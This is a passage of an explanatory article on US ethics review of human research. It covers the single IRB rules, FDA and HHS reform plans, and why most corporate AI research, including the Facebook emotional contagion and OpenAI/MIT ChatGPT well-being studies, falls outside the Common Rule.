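Before the agencies adopted the single IRB requirement, Michael Carome of the advocacy group Public Citizen objected that one board was unlikely to understand every site. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, reported that he was concerned about the local context, including ethical issues, the quality of the facilities and the practitioners' credentials.

The rule's own standards partly support the objection. An IRB is supposed to be sensitive to community attitudes and able to judge research against an institution's commitments and the applicable law. In a 30-hospital trial, a single board would need to know the local attitudes, commitments and laws for every hospital, perhaps across a dozen states, and it may be a commercial board with no ties to any of the hospitals.

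Hospital officials can supply some of the local information the board lacks, such as whether a surgeon is qualified or a clinic has the right equipment. They are less likely to tell the board that people nearby distrust researchers because of an earlier study, unless someone asks. The exception for tribal law deals with this problem for tribes, but other communities cannot insist on a board of their own unless a law gives them that right or the funding agency agrees.

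### The FDA's single IRB proposal

The single IRB requirement does not cover a drug trial that a company pays for itself. In September 2022, the FDA proposed a similar requirement for the multi-site studies it regulates, whoever funds them. On June 22, 2026, HHS announced a package of clinical trial reforms called Operation TrialBlazer, under which the FDA will continue work on that proposed rule. The law firm Ropes & Gray says most of the package is proposals, draft guidance, pilots and requests for information rather than binding law. HHS also plans a roundtable on IRB reform but had not set a date when the firm wrote.

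The firm expects the proposal to affect hospitals and universities that still conduct their own reviews of industry-funded trials. These institutions would need to know who chooses the board, who checks state law, and who keeps records and reports problems. Institutions have faced these questions under the Common Rule, but company trials also involve commercial sponsors, contractors and many kinds of site.

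HHS's main argument is speed. In the United States, a company can take well over a year to go from its first formal meeting with the FDA to enrolling a patient, whereas HHS says Australian trials begin fewer than 70 days after the final protocol is submitted. HHS also notes that China's share of early-stage trials overtook that of the United States in 2021. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of ethics review. If IRB approval typically takes no more than 120 days, much of the American delay must come from other steps.

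The FDA's other September 2022 proposal, which would bring its consent and IRB rules closer to the Common Rule, is proceeding separately. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew-language *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Human Research*, reports that the agency plans to complete it in July 2027.

### Plans for another revision

HHS is also considering a further revision of the Common Rule. Possible changes listed in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* include clearer terminology, wider exemptions for some low-risk research, and more flexible handling of "de minimis protocol changes". The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* from APLU, an association of public universities, lists the plan at the proposed rule stage (RIN 0937-AA16), and *Public Policy Research Ethics Resources*, a tracker run by the research ethics organization PRIM&R, describes it as an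 "Upcoming Proposed Rule". HHS published no proposal before fiscal 2026 ended in September, and it appears to have published none by early December.

Small changes to approved studies best illustrate the case for flexibility. Investigators must currently get IRB approval before making any change, except to remove an immediate hazard to subjects. One experienced reviewer can approve a minor change, but even correcting a spelling mistake in a questionnaire may have to wait for that approval. Wider exemptions could also give boards more time for riskier studies. According to Blizovsky, HHS also argues that the rule should better fit health systems in which research and quality improvement are part of routine care. In 2015 the agencies tried to separate research from quality improvement, but they abandoned the attempt.

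Researchers have also pressed for simpler rules. *NASEM Calls for Simplified Federal Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), by FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, describes a National Academies report with 53 options for simplifying research regulation, including the rules on human subjects. The federation itself objects to the National Institutes of Health's wide definition of a clinical trial, which it says places burdensome requirements on its scientists.

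Critics point out that fewer reviews can mean less protection. According to Blizovsky, HHS concedes in its agenda entry that some studies would receive less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes unevenly. Blizovsky also asks what the existing exemptions and expedited procedures lack, and whether people with an interest in finishing a study quickly would be judging its risks. The answer depends on who would decide that a study is exempt and what records they would have to keep. In a similar dispute before the 2018 revision, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin warned that surveys and interviews can be intrusive even though they are not physically invasive.

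The most heated criticism concerns "undue influence", a term that HHS wants to clarify. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) argues that the administration would weaken protection for vulnerable people to help private industry make money. *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* (butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid, 2026) expresses fear for immigration detainees, prisoners, children, Medicaid patients and people in nursing homes.

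Without a proposed text, nobody can tell whether these fears are justified. The Common Rule uses the term several times but does not define it. A definition could help IRBs judge hard cases, such as a doctor recruiting their own patients, but a narrow one could excuse such recruitment. The plan does not mention changing the separate parts of the HHS regulations that protect prisoners and children. Medicaid patients and nursing home residents have no separate part protecting them, so they would have more to lose if HHS chose a narrow definition.

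## Why most corporate AI research falls outside the rule

Federal ethics review has been tied to federal funding since before the Common Rule. In 1966 the US Surgeon General made review a condition of Public Health Service research grants, according to *Recovering the History of Informed Consent for Data Science* (Sedenberg and Hoffmann, 2016). Most corporate AI research is outside the Common Rule because companies do it without federal support, and so never accept such a condition. If a company develops a chatbot with its own revenue or its investors' money, the rule does not apply to its studies, even if the data are intimate or the users are vulnerable. Selling the chatbot to a federal agency does not ordinarily change this, because buying a product is different from supporting research.

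### What would stay outside if funding did not matter

Even if Congress extended the rule to privately funded research, much product testing would still fall outside it unless the rule's definitions also changed. A company that shows two greetings to different groups of chatbot users just to choose between them is probably not seeking generalizable knowledge. If it also designs the test to learn how greetings affect people's trust in machines, the test becomes research. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the company had that second purpose.

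The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), whose advice to HHS is not binding, would allow less room for this argument. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), the committee accepts that collecting data to train or validate an algorithm is not research if developers will apply the algorithm only to the original dataset. If they intend to use it on other people or on future data, as the developers of nearly every commercial model do, the committee compares the work to developing a diagnostic test and recommends the same degree of oversight. But a company can build a tool that works for new users without trying to produce generalizable knowledge.

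Other AI research would fall outside the rule because of the words "about whom" in the definition of a human subject. Someone who hires people to mark errors in a chatbot's arithmetic learns about the chatbot, not about the people. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that IRBs such as the one at Stanford, their own university, do not treat a study of an algorithm as human subjects research, and that most AI research therefore gets no IRB review.

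SACHRP warned against relying on those two words when researchers hold identifiable private information. It considered a project that studies human faces using images scraped from websites. One could argue that such images are not really "about" the people in them. The committee did not think the rule's drafters had meant for this question to be asked, and it feared that asking it would complicate exemption decisions. In an earlier version of the advice, which HHS dates to July 2022, the committee had said more simply that people whose identifiable private information is used in AI research should count as human subjects.

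Training data would often fall outside the rule too, because much of it is public, unidentified or covered by exemption 4. SACHRP concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective", because the exemptions predate the widespread use of large datasets. Studies that did need review would probably count as minimal risk and qualify for a waiver of consent. The committee also asked whether AI lets researchers create "virtual subjects" by inferring sensitive facts about people without naming them.

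### The bar on long-range effects

Even full IRB review would leave out most harm to society, because section 111(a)(2) keeps boards from weighing the long-range effects of applying new knowledge. Suppose a laboratory pays volunteers to talk with a model built to change political opinions. An IRB would consider whether the conversations might distress or mislead the volunteers and whether the laboratory protects their privacy, but not the chance that a government later uses the model on millions of voters.

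According to SACHRP, most IRBs would read this provision as preventing them from protecting groups against profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. The committee objected that a board may count the expected benefits of new knowledge to society but not the corresponding harms. It recommended that HHS set up forums on the interests of affected groups and issue guidance on weighing group harms when it decides which AI projects to fund. That would help only with projects that seek HHS money.

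The bar does not cover harm to the subjects themselves. If a chatbot might make them lonelier during a study, an IRB should take that into account.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread between users without direct contact. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in June 2014, with Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University and Hancock's former graduate student Jamie Guillory. The next month, the journal's editor in chief, Inder Verma, warned in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's data collection might not have fully respected informed consent and the opportunity to opt out.

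Facebook's software hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some posts containing negative words from another. Depending on the user, each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden each time the feed loaded. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. When users saw fewer positive posts, their updates contained about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The changes were tiny. Facebook had not asked anyone to take part, and the paper treated users' acceptance of the company's general Data Use Policy as informed consent.

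Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study’s Authorship and Review* (2014), a post on the legal scholar James Grimmelmann's blog, compares differing accounts of Cornell's role. The paper credited all three authors with designing the research. Cornell said its two researchers took part in initial discussions, analyzed results and worked on the paper, but had no access to user data. Its IRB concluded that no review was necessary because Hancock was not directly engaged in human research. That is different from approving the study, but Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS, said the authors had told her the IRB had approved it.

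VentureBeat reported that Michelle Meyer, who distinguishes covered actors from covered activities, agreed that federal policy did not require Cornell to review the study. That seems right, because helping to design an experiment does not by itself make an institution "engaged" in it. PNAS has its own policy of following the Common Rule, but it let the paper stand. Verma noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the rule.

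If a federal grant had paid for the experiment, the Common Rule would have applied. The researchers wanted general knowledge about emotions, and changing what people see in order to measure their reactions is an intervention. Today's exemption 3 would not apply, because the users did not agree in advance. An IRB might still have waived consent if it accepted that the experiment was no riskier than ordinary use of Facebook, which filters feeds all the time. People who study research ethics disagree about whether the experiment was acceptable. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* cites Meyer as a defender who encouraged more such studies, and Recuber as an opponent.

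### OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT users

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of how emotional use of ChatGPT relates to well-being. For the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness or affection. No one read the conversations for the study. OpenAI also collected 4,076 survey responses and followed about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode over three months.

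The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomized trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more. The researchers did not assign the amount of use beyond the minimum, so the result does not show that heavy use caused the harm. They also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

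OpenAI and MIT obtained approval for the trial from WCG, a commercial IRB, and the participants gave explicit consent. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes only the trial as IRB-approved, not the analysis of conversations and surveys. A university's involvement makes review likely, but the Common Rule would have required review only if a federal agency had supported the trial or MIT had extended its assurance to cover it.

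If the rule had applied to the first study, OpenAI might have needed IRB review for that as well. The conversations were private, and classifying them with software still uses them. OpenAI linked the classifications and survey answers to internal user identifiers, so its researchers might have been able to identify the users. That could have ruled out the part of exemption 4 that covers information recorded without identifiers. The study would probably have received expedited review with a waiver of consent. A reviewer would have checked the privacy safeguards, but users would not have received a consent form.

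Phang and colleagues set a stricter standard for experiments than Facebook had. They wrote that platform users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, which is one reason they recruited separate participants for the trial. No federal research rule requires OpenAI or its competitors to meet that standard when they test products at their own expense.

### Paid annotators

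AI developers also pay many people to label data, write examples and try to provoke bad answers from models. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that these workers are human subjects only when researchers analyze information about them, rather than information that merely comes from them.

In one study, some workers wrote ordinary questions about a passage, while others earned an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. These workers were subjects because the researchers compared the two groups' questions to learn how the task affected the workers' behavior. Workers who label parts of speech to train a model are not subjects. Researchers often do such labeling themselves, and nobody thinks this makes them subjects of their own experiments.

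IRBs do not all follow this reasoning. Under Whittier College's guidance, interviews about things, products or policies may fall outside the rule, while Loyola University's guidance treats almost any interaction with participants that leads to publication as covered. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, favors including crowdworkers in ethics review because it could protect them from harm. Kaushik and colleagues would rather rely on employment and workplace safety law to protect workers who are not research subjects. Their position fits the text of the rule better, but if labor protections are weak, it leaves someone hired to elicit abusive language from a chatbot with little protection.

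The distinction also creates a loophole. One team can pay workers to write examples, use the examples only to train a language model, and release the dataset with anonymous worker codes. A second team can then study how the workers differ. Review may not be required for either project, although it would be for a single project that did both. In one case involving public datasets, a group that had no contact with the workers trained models to predict which of them had written a given text. A single team can also get the same result by splitting its work into two protocols.

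Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the rule's list of things an investigator might do with information from an interaction, so that the first team would need approval. They also want IRBs to consider related studies together, which would deal with the split protocols. They acknowledge that this is harder because machine learning researchers often think of new questions after collecting the data.

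A company that collects the data with its own money does not need this loophole, because the rule does not apply to it. If the company gives a university data that cannot readily be traced to anyone, the university's work can also fall outside the rule. *The Upworthy Research Archive*, a low-risk example, contains 32,487 experiments by the media company Upworthy. Cornell's IRB decided that the academic project to publish them was outside the federal rules because the dataset had no information about individuals and the company had run the experiments alone, years earlier. According to *United in Big Data?*, a survey of scholars' opinions, researchers who work with companies risk being accused of trying to avoid regulation.

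### How often AI papers report review

Published papers give only a rough idea of how much AI research an ethics board has seen. Kaushik and colleagues cite a count of papers from three leading language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020. Of the 703 papers that used crowdworkers, only 14, or about 2 percent, mentioned IRB review or an exemption.

McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used a language model to search the proceedings of two broader AI conferences for papers that collected new data from people. At NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, 53.6 percent of these papers reported independent ethical review, compared with 9.9 percent at AAAI from 2021 to 2023. Across both conferences, 25.8 percent reported review and 17.5 percent reported obtaining consent.

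The two counts cover different kinds of papers, so the higher figure does not show that practice improved. Some authors may have obtained review without mentioning it, and others may not have needed it. The counts also do not separate company papers from university papers, and they leave out research that companies never publish.

### When company research does get reviewed

A company's AI research may still need review if it has federal support or tests a medical device that the FDA regulates. A university partner may also require review under its own policies, but its board may not review the study if the university has only a narrow role, as in the Facebook case.

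A 2002 Maryland law requires anyone who conducts research on human subjects in the state to follow the federal regulations, regardless of who funds it. The law keeps the federal definitions and exemptions, so ordinary product testing can still fall outside it. In 2014 Grimmelmann and the law professor Leslie Meltzer Henry argued that Facebook had broken this law and asked the state's attorney general to act. Their complaint does not appear to have led to a court ruling on whether an online experiment run from another state counts as research in Maryland merely because some of its subjects live there.

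Other companies review research by choice. Microsoft Research set up an ethics review program in 2013 that, according to Bernstein and colleagues, considers effects on communities and societies as well as individuals, which makes it broader than an IRB in that respect. Facebook's Kramer said in 2014 that the company had improved its internal review since the News Feed experiment and would learn from the reaction to the paper.

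McKee explains why such promises may not be enough. Companies have commercial reasons to run studies that are not in participants' interests, and they have far more money and legal knowledge than participants. Some ask people to sign confidentiality agreements before trying a new model. Even if the agreement allows people to report harm, its legal language may frighten them out of doing so.

### Proposals to extend review

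The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which advised President Clinton, recommended in 2001 that federal protections cover all research with human participants, whether publicly or privately funded. It also wanted Congress to create a single federal office to oversee those protections. The wider coverage would have included a privately funded experiment like Facebook's, but on its own it would have done little about product tests, studies of models or training on public data. Congress did not adopt the proposal, and the agencies later dropped even their narrower plan for clinical trials.

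Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the more targeted DETOUR Act in 2019, and it returned in 2021 and 2023 without becoming law. It mainly addressed manipulative web design, but it would also have required online services with more than 100 million users to get informed consent for behavioral or psychological experiments and to submit the experiments to an independent review board. These requirements would have applied regardless of federal funding. Under the 2019 text, however, each company would have chosen its own board, and the bill would not have covered smaller AI companies.

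Stanford's Ethics and Society Review addresses the harms that IRBs must ignore. Researchers who want a grant from the university's AI institute describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. Faculty from several disciplines comment, and the institute withholds the money until the review is complete. When one team proposed AI tutors, the panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers and whether the software would underserve students likely to drop out. The team agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them with diverse groups.

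In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, asked 16 teams to respond to its concerns and eventually supported every project. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 smaller projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58 percent said the process had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. The results are encouraging, but the people who created the process also evaluated it and did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand. The survey also cannot show whether the changes prevented harm.

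The program has since grown. In a submission to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) counted more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funds. Reviewers raised concerns about bias in 80 percent of projects and about deliberate misuse in 61 percent. A company could copy the process by tying it to computing time or, as Bernstein and colleagues suggest, to hiring. But the company's executives would decide how much influence its panel had, whereas Stanford's panel has influence because researchers need the grant.

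*Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* proposes another option, involving the public in judging such experiments. It notes that studies can raise problems of consent and deception even after an ethics committee has approved them.

### The case against more review

Critics of IRBs doubt that the existing system is worth extending. *The Censor's Hand* (2015), by the law professor Carl Schneider, argues that boards delay or prevent valuable research and that nobody has shown that they do enough good to justify this. The lack of evidence doesn't show that boards fail, however, since GAO found that federal regulators had not measured how well IRBs protect people. Reviewing every experiment could be a very large burden for online companies that, like Upworthy, run tens of thousands of them. A workable law would have to let most low-risk tests proceed without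 individual review, which again raises the question of who decides which tests are low-risk.

Meyer has also pointed out that if the law covers only experiments, a company needs permission to try a change on half its users but not to impose the same untested change on all of them. Review could then discourage companies from finding out whether their products hurt people. Supporters of review can answer that some experiments, such as Facebook's, expose people to changes they would not otherwise have encountered. That answer is weaker when a company tests a feature it was about to release anyway.

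The legal scholar Philip Hamburger objects to IRBs on free-speech grounds. He compares them to the licensing of the press, because researchers must get permission before they ask questions or gather information to publish, and he argues that the government uses funding to impose a restriction it could not order directly. His objection would apply more strongly to a mandate for all private research than to the Common Rule, because companies could not avoid the mandate by declining a grant. The FDA already requires review of privately funded drug trials, but giving someone a drug is plainly conduct rather than speech. Many AI studies consist of asking questions, analyzing text or changing what a chatbot writes, and courts might well treat some of those activities as speech.

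The historian Zachary Schrag argues in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials designed the rules for medical research and then imposed them on the social sciences without understanding those fields. SACHRP concedes part of this point for AI, noting that the rules respond mainly to harms in biomedical research. Sedenberg and Hoffmann reply that informed consent has always changed with the kind of research it governs, so a poor fit with online data is a reason to adapt it rather than abandon it. Bernstein and colleagues see some advantage in running Stanford's review outside the IRB system, because they can revise the process as they learn and avoid complex regulations that may encourage box-ticking. But a company could use the same freedom to weaken its review.
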